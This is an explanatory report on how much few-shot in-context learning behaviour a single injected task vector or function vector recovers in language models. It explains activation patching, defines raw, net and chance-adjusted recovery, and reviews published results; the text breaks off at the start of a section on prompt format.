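# How Much of Few-Shot Prompted Behavior a Single Injected Vector Recovers

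## Few-shot prompts, hidden states and the injection of a vector

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, without changes to its weights, the numbers set by training. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its correct output. Two groups of researchers independently found that a single vector (a list of a few thousand numbers), taken from inside a model while it processes demonstrations, can make the model do the same task on a prompt without any. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied one whole internal state. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the outputs of a few of the model's components.

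### A prompt with demonstrations and a prompt without

Take the prompt

> hot → cold, up → down, big →

A capable model continues it with "small". Nothing in the text names the task, and the model has only two demonstrations to go on. The last input, "big", is the query. The arrow is a separator, a symbol that marks the place where an output is due. Without the demonstrations, this remains:

> big →

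Here "small" is one continuation among many. The arrow might as well lead to "bigger", to "BIG" or to a French translation.

The terms "few-shot prompt" and "zero-shot prompt" come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. A few-shot prompt contains a few demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. In that paper, the zero-shot prompt still includes a plain-language instruction. Experiments with injected vectors usually remove the instruction too, leaving only the query, sometimes in a bare question-and-answer template. This is necessary because an instruction such as "give the opposite" would specify the task, and the experiment needs a prompt that doesn't.

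### What a transformer computes at each position

The models in these experiments are decoder-only transformers, which produce text by predicting one token after another. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Suppose every word, arrow and comma above is one token, so the few-shot prompt has ten. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The running sum at a position is often called the residual stream.

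The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, which Hendel and colleagues used, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Our ten-token prompt therefore produces 320 hidden states in this model, not counting the embeddings. The 30-billion version has 60 layers and hidden states of 6,656 numbers.

For the last position, Todd and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

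> h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + m(ℓ) + Σ a(ℓ, j)

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, m(ℓ) is the output of a feed-forward block, and a(ℓ, j) is the output of the j-th attention head in that layer, with the sum running over all heads. The feed-forward block works on the vector at its own position and nothing else. Attention heads bring in material from elsewhere. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the computation: at position i, a head forms a weighted sum of the vectors at positions 1 to i, transforms that sum linearly, and adds the result to the state at i. The weights depend on the hidden states themselves, so they change from prompt to prompt. Positions after i are out of reach.

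Normalization, the remaining operation in a layer, also processes each position separately. Only attention therefore moves information from one token to another, and *Sightline* (2026) bases its theory of data flow on this fact. The paper notes that hybrid models are an exception, because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a transformer with no layers. Such a model can predict the next token only from the current one, so it would give the same continuation after every arrow.

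The last arrow is therefore special, because the model turns the final hidden state at that position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "small" must get the highest one. Before the first layer, that position holds only the embedding of an arrow. Attention heads in one layer or another must bring in information about "big", along with whatever the model has extracted from "hot → cold" and "up → down".

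### One injection, step by step

The simplest experiment runs like this.

1. Run the model on "hot → cold, up → down, big →".
2. Save the hidden state at the last arrow after a middle layer, say layer 14 of 32.
3. Run the model afresh on "big →" alone, as far as layer 14.
4. Replace the hidden state at the arrow with the saved one.
5. Let layers 15 to 32 finish, and read off the most probable next token.

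If that token is "small", and a run on "big →" without the injection gives a different token, the saved state has carried over something that depended on the demonstrations. The second run received one of the 320 hidden states from the first run.

The result could be misleading because "big" was also in the first prompt, so the saved state may contain only the word "small" and not the rule. To avoid this, Hendel and colleagues end the first prompt with a different, dummy query.

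The choice of layer also matters. Before the first layer, the saved vector is the embedding of an arrow, so replacing another arrow's embedding with it changes nothing (leaving aside models whose embeddings include position). After the last layer, the saved vector already determines the output, so the second run can only repeat the answer to the first run's query. If a state encodes the rule but not yet the answer, it must lie between these two points. Hendel and colleagues look for it by testing layers one by one on a development set, a batch of examples held back for such choices.

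Replacing the hidden state at the arrow also erases any information about "big" gathered there in the first 14 layers. The model can still use the query, because the hidden states at "big", one position to the left, are unchanged and attention heads in layers 15 to 32 can read them. Hendel and colleagues point out that the second token of the short prompt doesn't have to be an arrow, since the injection overwrites its hidden state.

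### What a successful injection is evidence for

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Researchers used it on language models well before they used it to study in-context learning. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) lists patching of whole layers, attention heads and individual neurons. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the prompt that supplies the activations the source and the prompt that receives them the destination.

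Heimersheim and Nanda warn in their guide that a patch that restores a behavior shows the patched activity is sufficient for it, but not whether it is necessary. Testing necessity requires patching in the other direction, from a run without the behavior into a run with it. In their toy circuit, either of two components can produce the output alone. Restoring either one brings the behavior back, but damaging just one in a normal run has no effect because the other still works. So even if injecting a vector yields "small" after "big →", an ordinary few-shot run may not depend on that vector.

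They also stress that patching can only detect differences between the two prompts. "Big →" lacks the antonym rule, but it also lacks any sign that the answer should be a single English word, so part of what an injected vector contributes may be format. To address this, Todd and colleagues also inject the vector into a few-shot prompt with shuffled outputs, such as "hot → down, up → cold, big →". This prompt keeps the original's layout and vocabulary but breaks the pairing between inputs and outputs, so a vector that helps there must supply more than the layout.

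### Replacing a state, adding to it, and where

Patching, in the strict sense, replaces one hidden state with another. Many experiments instead add the injected vector v to h, the state the short prompt had produced at that point, so the new state is h + v. This keeps what the model had already computed about "big" and shifts it by v. This report calls both methods injection, though they are different interventions. Addition is the natural choice when v is not a complete hidden state, for instance when it is the difference between two states, because replacing h with that difference would leave the model without everything the two states had in common. Addition also lets the experimenter adjust the strength of the injection by changing α in h + αv.

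An added vector can still be a hidden state or an average of several. In their opening experiment, Todd and colleagues averaged the last-token state over a set of antonym prompts, then added the average at one layer while the model processed a new word. Because the prompts end in different queries, averaging should dilute what is specific to any one prompt and keep what they share. Averaging is thus another way to address the problem that the dummy query solves.

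Methods also differ in where they inject the vector. Hendel and colleagues intervene at one layer and one position. Todd and colleagues also use one layer and the final token, but when the model generates several words, they add the vector at each new position too. Other methods add a vector at every position in every layer. On the two tokens of "big →" in a 32-layer model, this changes 64 hidden states directly instead of one, and the phrase "a single injected vector" covers both kinds of intervention.

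### Three kinds of vector, and a fourth with a borrowed name

Hendel and colleagues define a task vector as the hidden state at the last separator token of a few-shot prompt. The vector replaces a hidden state in the new run.

Todd and colleagues' function vector omits most of the hidden state. They take the attention heads they find matter most for in-context tasks (ten of the 448 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters), average each head's output over many prompts for one task, and add the averages together. They then add this sum to the hidden state at one layer, usually about a third of the way up the model. Although the chosen heads sit in different layers, Todd and colleagues justify combining their outputs on the grounds that every layer adds to the same running sum, described above, which gives nearby layers a common space in which their outputs can be averaged and summed.

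Sheng Liu and colleagues introduced in-context vectors. According to *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), the experimenter collects pairs of texts, such as a toxic sentence and a polite rewriting of it, records how the model's activity differs between the two, and extracts a direction from those differences. The experimenter then adds this direction at all layers and all token positions, with an adjustable strength. The method does not involve identifying which components are responsible for the behavior. Brumley and colleagues see this as the main contrast with function vectors, which are built starting from individual attention heads.

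The literature does not consistently distinguish between "task vector" and "function vector". In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) treat the terms as synonyms and use "task vector" throughout. They average the hidden states at the arrows of many prompts and add the resulting vector to the new run, so their method falls somewhere between the two original procedures.

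A worse confusion comes from model editing, where "task vector" had an established meaning before any of this. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, train a model further on some task and subtract the old weights from the new ones:

> τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained)

This τ has one entry per weight, so it has billions of entries in a model the size of LLaMA 7B, whereas a hidden state has 4,096. Adding τ at full strength to the original weights reproduces the fine-tuned model, and the change affects every later prompt. Injecting a hidden state does not change the weights and affects only the run that receives it. Hendel and colleagues reused the term "task vector" for a hidden state and acknowledge the overlap in a footnote. Work on in-context learning uses the term in their sense, but the older sense is still current, for example in *When is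 Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), so a search for "task vector" turns up both.

### What the injected run has to do without

In an ordinary few-shot run, the demonstrations can influence the answer at any depth. Attention heads in layers 15 to 32 at the last arrow can still attend to "cold" and "down". The hidden states at "big" also differ from those in the injected run, because the model computed them with the demonstrations in context. The injected run lacks both influences. In its simplest version, the model processes the query without demonstrations, and everything it gets from them is in one vector at one position.

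Hendel and colleagues propose that in-context learning itself works by compressing the demonstrations into a single vector. This is a claim about how the model processes a few-shot prompt without any injection, so a successful injection does not settle it. An injection can directly measure how much of the demonstrations' effect remains when a single vector replaces them.

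## How the recovered share is defined and calculated

To measure what an injected vector recovers, an experimenter needs three accuracies on the same task. A_zero is the model's accuracy on the query alone, A_few is its accuracy with demonstrations in the prompt, and A_v is its accuracy on the query alone with the vector injected. Two shares follow from them:

> raw recovery = A_v / A_few
>
> net recovery = (A_v − A_zero) / (A_few − A_zero)

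Raw recovery is the injected run's accuracy divided by few-shot accuracy. Net recovery subtracts zero-shot accuracy from both before dividing, which gives the share of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy that the vector closes. Hendel and colleagues report a raw figure, as does *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), which takes vectors from eight-demonstration prompts in Google's Gemma 3 models and divides the accuracy they produce by eight-shot accuracy.

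### A worked example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, ran Llama-13B on 33 tasks, most of them with one-word answers, using 50 test prompts per task and five repetitions. Average accuracy was 10.28% on the query alone, 72.26% with a task vector in place of the hidden state at the arrow, and 81.52% with four demonstrations. Therefore

> raw recovery = 72.26 / 81.52 ≈ 0.89
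>
> net recovery = (72.26 − 10.28) / (81.52 − 10.28) = 61.98 / 71.24 ≈ 0.87

The two shares are close because the model's accuracy without demonstrations was so low. If r is raw recovery and z is A_zero / A_few, net recovery is (r − z) / (1 − z), and raw recovery exceeds it by z(1 − r) / (1 − z). Here z is about 0.13 and the difference is under two percentage points, which is close to the noise in the experiment. Hendel and colleagues report 80–90% for their vectors and 10–20% for the zero-shot baseline. If both are fractions of few-shot accuracy, their net recovery is between 75% and 89%.

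### When the model can already do part of the task

Raw and net recovery differ widely when zero-shot accuracy is high. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compared several kinds of vector on eight text-classification benchmarks, such as sorting news by topic. They compared probabilities only among the permitted labels, so the model always gave one of them. LLaMA-2-13B scored 59.15% with no demonstrations, 82.97% with thirty, and 60.02% with a function vector. Raw recovery is therefore 72%, while net recovery is 4%.

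Raw recovery can be high even when the vector lowers accuracy. In a side experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Kwon and colleagues averaged the difference between few-shot and zero-shot states at the final layer and added that fixed vector to every query. Accuracy fell from 63.48% zero-shot to 55.72% with the vector, compared with 82.66% with demonstrations. The raw share is therefore 67%, while the net share is about −40%.

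Net recovery is the better default, but it becomes erratic when demonstrations barely help. On film reviews, Qwen-3-8B scored 92.40% without demonstrations and 93.28% with them, and a function vector lowered it to 90.24%. That loss of about two points gives a net recovery of −245%, because the denominator, the gain from demonstrations, is only 0.88 points. Raw recovery is 97%, but neither figure is very informative when there is so little to recover.

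To average across tasks, one can compute a share for each task and average the shares, or average the accuracies and then divide once. With net recovery, one task with a tiny gap can badly distort an average of shares. The Llama-13B figures above come from averaged accuracies.

### Ten demonstrations in the vector, four in the denominator

The 89% and 87% figures are flawed because each vector draws on more demonstrations than the few-shot prompts it is compared with. Dong and colleagues extracted each vector from a prompt with ten demonstrations, while the few-shot accuracy in the denominator comes from prompts with four.

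The Llama-13B comparison stops at four demonstrations. Injecting the vector into the four-shot prompt raised average accuracy from 81.52% to 84.66%. Ten demonstrations probably provide information that four don't, though a favorable choice of layer may explain part of the gain. If ten-shot accuracy were 85%, raw recovery would be 85% and net recovery 83%. Even if ten-shot accuracy were 100%, raw recovery would be 72% and net recovery 69%. Using four-shot accuracy as the baseline therefore overstates the vector's recovery, probably by a few points.

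Dong and colleagues do make a matched comparison, on the smaller Llama-7B. They test sixteen mappings, such as singular to plural and English to French, counting each direction separately. Accuracy averages 91.6% with ten demonstrations and 84.5% with a vector derived from ten demonstrations, for a raw recovery of 92%. They don't report zero-shot accuracies for these mappings, so net recovery is unknown.

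### What the vector is worth in demonstrations

A third measure, which requires no ceiling, is the number of demonstrations in the prompt that would give the same accuracy as the vector. On Llama-13B, this number is about two. Accuracy is 72.26% with the vector and 72.92% with two demonstrations, a difference well within the variation between repetitions.

The same result can be described as recovering 87% of the gap or, much less impressively, as matching two demonstrations with a vector built from ten. The first demonstration raises average accuracy by about 48 points, the second by 15 and the fourth by only 3, so a vector can close most of the gap while performing only as well as a prompt with very few examples.

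The average also hides large differences between kinds of task. The table gives percent accuracy for the experiment's five classes of task. Knowledge tasks require facts such as a country's capital, algorithmic tasks require results such as the next letter of the alphabet, and linguistic tasks require forms such as a verb's past tense. Bijection tasks mix a mapping with its inverse. The last column contains values interpolated between neighboring accuracies.

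| Task class | 0-shot | 1-shot | 2-shot | 3-shot | 4-shot | With vector | Worth in demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 6.9 | 69.5 | 78.8 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 68.8 | 1.0 |
| Algorithmic | 15.6 | 73.7 | 85.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 2.4 |
| Translation | 7.0 | 57.8 | 75.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 73.5 | 1.9 |
| Linguistic | 12.4 | 56.2 | 76.8 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 85.2 | 3.2 |
| Bijection | 8.3 | 44.8 | 56.5 | 62.2 | 67.2 | 50.7 | 1.5 |
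| All tasks | 10.3 | 58.1 | 72.9 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 72.3 | 2.0 |

(The one-shot and three-shot averages in the bottom row are calculations from the class means, with weights of 4, 6, 6, 9 and 9. These weights reproduce the averages that Dong and colleagues print for zero, two and four demonstrations.)

On knowledge tasks, the vector reaches 68.8%, about the same as one demonstration (69.5%). On linguistic tasks, it reaches 85.2%, compared with 56.2% for one demonstration, and it also outperforms three. A plausible reason is that one verb pair often fits several rules. For example, "cut → cut" could be the past tense or plain copying, but ten pairs make the rule clear. A single country and its capital leave less doubt about the rule, so later demonstrations on knowledge tasks may add something other than the rule's identity.

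These numbers are relevant to Dong and colleagues' theory that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from the originals. In the small linear transformers they trained on regression problems, performance with a vector followed a similar pattern to performance with one example. In Llama-13B, the vector raises accuracy more than one demonstration does in four of the five classes. This doesn't refute the theory, since a blend of ten examples may well be more informative than one picked at random. But the theory shouldn't be read as predicting that a vector will match one-shot accuracy.

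The measure becomes unreliable where the curve flattens. Algorithmic accuracy is the same with three demonstrations as with four, and knowledge accuracy falls slightly from three to four, so near the top of the curve a one-point difference can correspond to several demonstrations or to none.

### Why 50% can mean nothing

Subj is a benchmark in which the model labels sentences as subjective or objective. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA-2-13B scored 49.80% on it with no demonstrations, 82.28% with thirty, and 50.00% with a function vector. Raw recovery is 61% (50.00/82.28), but random guessing would also score about 50%. All five repetitions with the function vector gave exactly 50.00%, as expected if the model gave every sentence the same label on an evenly split test set.

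Net recovery is correctly low in this case, at under 1%, because zero-shot accuracy was already at chance. It is misleading when the model may answer with any word. Suppose a model scores 5% on film reviews without demonstrations, mostly because it doesn't reply with "positive" or "negative", and 90% with them. A vector that conveys only the two permitted words would raise accuracy to 50%. Raw recovery would be 56% and net recovery 53%, even though the vector recovered only the answer format and none of the classification.

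The remedy is to subtract chance, c, in place of zero-shot accuracy:

> chance-adjusted recovery = (A_v − c) / (A_few − c)

This gives 0% for the film-review example. For classification, c should be the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which exceeds 50% if the labels are unbalanced. For open vocabulary tasks such as translation, c is close to zero, so the adjustment changes little. Some tasks fall in between because the model can narrow the answer to two candidates without inferring the rule. For example, when the task is to flip the case of a letter, Dong and colleagues describe accuracy near 50% as near-random, because the model finds the right letter and then guesses its case.

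Todd and colleagues leave out tasks on which the model with demonstrations does no better than the most-common-label baseline. One such task is picking the alphabetically first word from a list, where GPT-J does no better than random. Excluding these tasks is sensible because no vector can recover a skill that the demonstrations failed to induce, but it also means that their averages describe only tasks that few-shot prompting can handle.

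### Which queries count

Todd and colleagues also filter individual queries, keeping only those the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations. They interpret accuracy on this subset as the proportion of the model's task performance that the vector encodes. Few-shot accuracy on the subset is 100% by construction, so A_v is already a raw recovery.

Keeping only the queries that the model answers correctly with demonstrations raises the accuracy measured with the vector but lowers the recovered share. If the model answers 80 of 100 queries correctly with demonstrations and 60 with the vector, and 56 queries are in both groups, then accuracy with the vector is 60% over all queries and 56 / 80 = 70% over the filtered ones. Raw recovery falls from 60 / 80 = 75% to 70%, because the filter removes the four queries that the model answers correctly only with the vector. Comparing a filtered accuracy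 with an unfiltered one therefore makes the filtered vector look stronger than it is.

Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J experiment without the filter and found nearly the same accuracies, with slight drops on a few tasks.

### Who picks the layer, and on what data

Hendel and colleagues choose the injection layer on a development set, and Todd and colleagues mostly fix it in advance. Dong and colleagues report the layer with the highest accuracy and mention no separate development set. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) sweeps over both layer and injection strength to get one quality score per vector.

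Choosing the best layer on the test queries inflates A_v but not A_few, because the few-shot run involves no choice of layer. With 50 queries and a true accuracy of 72%, sampling error has a standard deviation of about six points, so if several neighboring layers are equally good, the highest score among them will partly reflect luck. The inflation is smaller than six points might suggest, because every layer is tested on the same queries and the layers' errors are therefore correlated. It shrinks to almost nothing if a single layer is used for all tasks, because the average is then taken over more than 1,600 queries.

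A development set avoids the inflation, but its size affects the result. Kwon and colleagues first gave Hendel and colleagues' method 32 labelled examples for choosing the layer. In a follow-up, they gave all methods the same 256 training queries, and the average accuracy of Hendel and colleagues' method with LLaMA-3.1-8B on the same benchmarks rose from 70.75% to 72.32%. This raised its net recovered share from 38% to 46%.

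### What counts as a correct answer

Hendel and colleagues use only tasks whose answers are a single token. Todd and colleagues allow longer answers but usually check just the first token. When they test their vectors in ordinary sentences, they accept the answer anywhere in the generated text (five tokens in their antonym test). Checking only the first token raises the scores of both the few-shot run and the injected run, but it raises the injected run's score more if the vector's influence fades after that token.

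When a task has no single right answer, as is the case for many tasks, experimenters score the outputs with a judge, either a trained classifier or another language model. Raw recovery is unreliable for these scores because it depends on where the scale begins. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, the model scores 2 without demonstrations, 4 with them and 3 with the vector. Raw recovery is 75%. Subtracting one from every score, so that the scale starts at zero, lowers it to 67% even though the outputs are the same. Net recovery is 50% in both cases, but it is valid only if the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, which is hard to verify for a judge's scores.

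Raw recovery does not work for error measures, because a higher ratio then means a worse vector. On a linear regression task, Kwon and colleagues found a mean squared error of 3.97 with demonstrations and 5.97 with a task vector, which gives a raw recovery of 150%.

### The same accuracy from different answers

The few-shot run and the vector run can both score 80% and still disagree on 40 of 100 queries, if each one's 20 mistakes are on queries the other gets right. Raw and net recovery would both be 100%. Whether this counts as full recovery depends on the aim. Someone replacing a long prompt to save compute may not care which queries the model gets right, but this should matter a great deal to someone testing whether the vector carries the same information as the demonstrations.

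Kwon and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities behind the answers. For each query they take the few-shot distribution P_few and the distribution P_v from the injected run, and average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them over queries:

> d = average over queries of Σ P_few(y) · log [P_few(y) / P_v(y)]

The sum runs over the permitted labels y, and d is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the few-shot run gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 and the injected run gives it 0.55, both answer "positive" and accuracy is the same, but the divergence is about 0.41. If the injected run gave it 0.94 instead, the divergence would be nearly zero. The calculation doesn't require correct labels because the few-shot run is the reference, including its mistakes.

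In tests on two models, four benchmarks and four extraction methods, with 20 draws of demonstrations each, lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy, and most correlations had a magnitude above 0.6. Accuracy is a fair but loose proxy for agreement with the few-shot run. Divergence has the drawback of not being a share, but dividing it by the zero-shot run's divergence and subtracting the result from one would turn it into a share.

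### What a comparable figure requires

Two recovery figures can be compared only if both reports state A_zero, A_few, A_v and the chance level separately for each task. Both must also give the number of demonstrations used for the vector and in the few-shot prompt, any filter on tasks or queries, the scoring rule, and the data used to choose the injection's layer and strength. The separate accuracies matter most, because readers can use them to calculate raw, net or chance-adjusted recovery but can't work them out from a published ratio.

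## Recovery on tasks with one-word answers

Hendel et al. and Todd et al. first measured recovery in 2023, using tasks with one-word answers, such as "big → small". GPT-J is the only model that both studies tested. On average, injecting a vector closed about 55% to 90% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy. Much of that spread comes from how the experimenters built the vector, where they injected it, and which prompt they used.

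### Copying the state at the arrow

Hendel and colleagues chose 18 tasks with one-token answers. Six are algorithmic, such as giving the next letter or the last item of a list. Four are translations between English and French or Spanish, four are linguistic (plurals, past tenses), and four require factual knowledge, such as a person's native language. They tested three sizes of LLaMA, three sizes of Pythia (a family of open models) and GPT-J, ranging from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters.

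For each task, the researchers measured accuracy with the few-shot prompt, with the query alone, and with the query alone plus the patched state. They also tried blocking attention to the query while computing that state, which would have made the dummy query unnecessary, but accuracy was poor.

The patched runs kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy in every model, while the query alone gave 10–20%. The table shows percent accuracy for LLaMA-13B, averaged here across the separate tasks.

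| Category | Query alone | With vector | Few-shot | Raw recovery | Net recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (6 tasks) | 20.0 | 82.0 | 89.3 | 92% | 89% |
| Translation (4) | 18.5 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 85% | 81% |
| Linguistic (4) | 11.0 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 98% | 97% |
| Knowledge (4) | 7.5 | 76.0 | 84.5 | 90% | 89% |
| All 18 tasks | 14.9 | 79.3 | 86.8 | 91% | 90% |

Dong and colleagues' net figure of 87%, for a model of the same size on a different set of tasks, is close to this.

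The model is about as accurate on verb forms with the vector as with demonstrations. It gets 100% of past tenses and 96% of "-ing" forms right with the vector, compared with 98% and 96% with demonstrations. The vector does worse than demonstrations on translating French to English (54% against 72%) and giving the previous letter of the alphabet (34% against 50%), but better on giving the next letter (100% against 94%). Nearly all of these accuracies are multiples of two points, which suggests 50 test queries per task, so a gap of five points on one task means little.

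Model size made little difference in this range. Raw recovery, calculated the same way, is 87% for Pythia-2.8B and 91% for both LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. Most of Pythia's shortfall is in translation out of English. It gets 26% of Spanish words right with the vector and 76% with demonstrations, whereas from Spanish into English it gets 76% and 82%. Kharlapenko and colleagues decomposed the vectors for translation tasks in Google's Gemma 1 2B, found one component that the tasks share, and concluded that the model encodes the particular language separately. This might explain Pythia's results if its vector encodes "translate" but only weakly encodes "into Spanish", though nobody has checked this.

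### Summing the attention heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues wanted to know which components put the task into the hidden state. Since only attention moves information between tokens, they looked at attention heads, and they scored every head in the model:

1. For each task, run the model on 100 prompts with ten demonstrations, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on a prompt with shuffled outputs. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
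3. Average this rise over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all tasks (18 tasks for GPT-J). The result is the head's average indirect effect.
4. Sum the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects into the function vector.

The method uses the same heads for every task, and only their average outputs differ. These heads make up about 2% of the total in most of the models (100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B). Even the strongest head alone raises the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05 on average in GPT-J and less than 0.04 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, including more than ten heads in the sum brings little further gain on most tasks.

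When the model processes a few-shot prompt, these heads attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations ("cold" and "down" in the earlier example). Three of GPT-J's ten also behave as induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. The other seven don't show that pattern on random repeated text, so the group must do more than copy.

The main test used six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The researchers injected the vector at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. Few-shot accuracy is 100% because of the query filter described earlier, so net recovery can be calculated directly. In the shuffled columns, the baseline for net recovery is the accuracy with shuffled demonstrations.

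| Model | Query alone | With vector | Net recovery | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector | Net recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 55% | 39.1% | 90.8% | 85% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 54% | 32.5% | 90.7% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 82% | 52.3% | 96.5% | 93% |

On 34 further tasks, injecting the vector when the prompt contained only the query brought accuracy to 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. When the prompt also included shuffled demonstrations, accuracy with the vector reached 80.4% and 93.0%.

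Llama 2 70B does far better than the other two models, but the table is weak evidence that size is the reason. GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J and does no better. Both were trained on 400 to 475 billion tokens, while Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion. Training data may matter as much as size, and comparing these three models can't separate the two effects. The researchers describe the results for the three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) as largely consistent.

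Results also varied widely among the six tasks. In another GPT-J experiment, accuracy with only the query and the injected vector was 83% for capitals, 71% for capitalization, 48% for antonyms, 47% for plurals, 45% for French and 20% for past tenses. On four tasks from the wider set, the vector had almost no effect in GPT-J: finding synonyms, lowercasing a first letter, naming an athlete's sport and judging the sentiment of a film review. The low score for past tenses is surprising given the near-perfect score that Hendel and colleagues got in LLaMA-13B. The test includes only verbs that GPT-J handles correctly with demonstrations, so the low score can't come from a lack of knowledge of English verbs.

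### What shuffled demonstrations supply

With the same vector, GPT-J reaches 57.5% accuracy on the bare query and 90.8% after ten shuffled demonstrations. Shuffled prompts keep the layout and vocabulary of the original, which are enough to guess some tasks, so accuracy on them is 39.1% even without the injection. A bare query lacks these clues. Given only "21", for instance, GPT-J responds "I don't know", and given "Sunday" it repeats "Sunday".

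If the vector and the shuffled demonstrations worked independently, and either one was enough to produce a right answer, GPT-J's accuracy with both would be 1 − (0.609 × 0.425), or 74%. Its actual accuracy is 17 points higher, so the two probably complement each other on many queries, with the vector providing the mapping and the demonstrations providing the form of the answer.

The score with shuffled demonstrations is also partly a result of selection. Step 2 scores each head by how much it helps on a shuffled prompt, so the procedure picks the heads that do best in that setting. The bare query is the harder and more informative test of what one vector can replace.

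The vector carries some information about which answers are possible. Todd and colleagues decoded each function vector into a probability for every token in GPT-J's vocabulary. The vector for capitals favored "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for plurals favored words like "cards" and "stocks". They then built new vectors that decode to the same probabilities and injected those instead. Vectors that matched only the 100 most probable tokens reached 58% on capitals but 5% on antonyms, compared with 83% and 48% for the originals. Matching all 50,000 or so tokens brought antonyms back to 40%, but past tenses stayed at 7%, compared with 20% for the original. On capitals, the vector may help largely by making the model name a capital city, while the query determines which one. Antonyms have no similarly small set of answers, because almost any word can be the opposite of some other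 word.

### Why the middle layers work best

Replacing a hidden state fails near the first and last layers, for the reasons given earlier. Hendel and colleagues found that performance peaked in between in every model, at a similar layer despite the models' different depths.

A function vector, by contrast, is the same sum wherever the experimenter adds it, so missing information can't explain why it fails at some layers. It works in early and middle layers, but its effect drops sharply around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 48 of 80 in the 70B model, to almost nothing. Todd and colleagues infer that later layers compute the answer from the vector and the query, because a vector that merely raised the scores of certain words would work just as well in the last layers.

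Their second argument is that one function vector produces antonyms in both directions, which adding a fixed vector v to a word's representation cannot do. If adding v to "big" gave "small", adding v to "small" would have to give "big". Adding v twice would then return to the start, so v would have to be zero. Function vectors also handle cycles. GPT-J turns "Sunday" into "Monday" and "z" into "a" with a vector for "next item", and "Sunday" into "Saturday" with one for "previous item".

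Accuracy doesn't always drop in late layers. On tasks where the query already contains the answer, such as picking the fruit from a list of animals, GPT-J's accuracy is fairly even across layers. In Gemma 1 2B, however, Kharlapenko and colleagues found the strongest effect in the middle layers and used layer 12, though they measured the model's loss instead of its accuracy. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) also reports that the middle layers work best for relations between objects in pictures, in the vision-language models OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL.

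Adding all the heads' outputs at a single layer loses little accuracy. As a check on GPT-J, Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average output at the layer where that head sits, which spreads the injection over several layers. This gave about the same accuracy on the bare query for most of the six tasks, but lower accuracy on the French task and higher accuracy on the past-tense task.

### Why adding the average state fails

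Todd and colleagues' first experiment added the average last-token state to GPT-J, without separating out individual heads. This raised accuracy on the bare query only from 5.5% to 9.5%. When the prompt included shuffled demonstrations, adding the same average gave 79.5%. The average plainly contains a good deal of information about the mapping, but the model makes little use of it without demonstrations in the prompt.

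A function vector recovers more than the average state at layer 9 partly because it includes outputs from later layers. GPT-J's ten strongest heads include one in layer 12 and one in layer 24. A function vector includes both heads' outputs even when the experimenter adds it at layer 9, but the average state at layer 9 can't include them because the model hasn't computed them yet. Adding the average at a later layer helps, giving 24.3% on antonyms at layer 12.

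The other likely cause is that the average hidden state also contains much that is unrelated to the task, including whatever the final tokens of all few-shot prompts have in common. Injecting the average adds all of this to a hidden state that is already complete. The excess probably does less harm after shuffled demonstrations, where the receiving state closely resembles the average, than in the bare query, where it doesn't.

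Whole hidden states can be effective, even though adding the average state scored only 9.5% in GPT-J. In the same model, Hendel and colleagues replaced the state instead, chose the layer on a development set, and kept at least about 80% of few-shot accuracy. Their tasks and prompts were different, so the two results aren't a controlled comparison of replacing with adding.

### Dependence on the prompt's format

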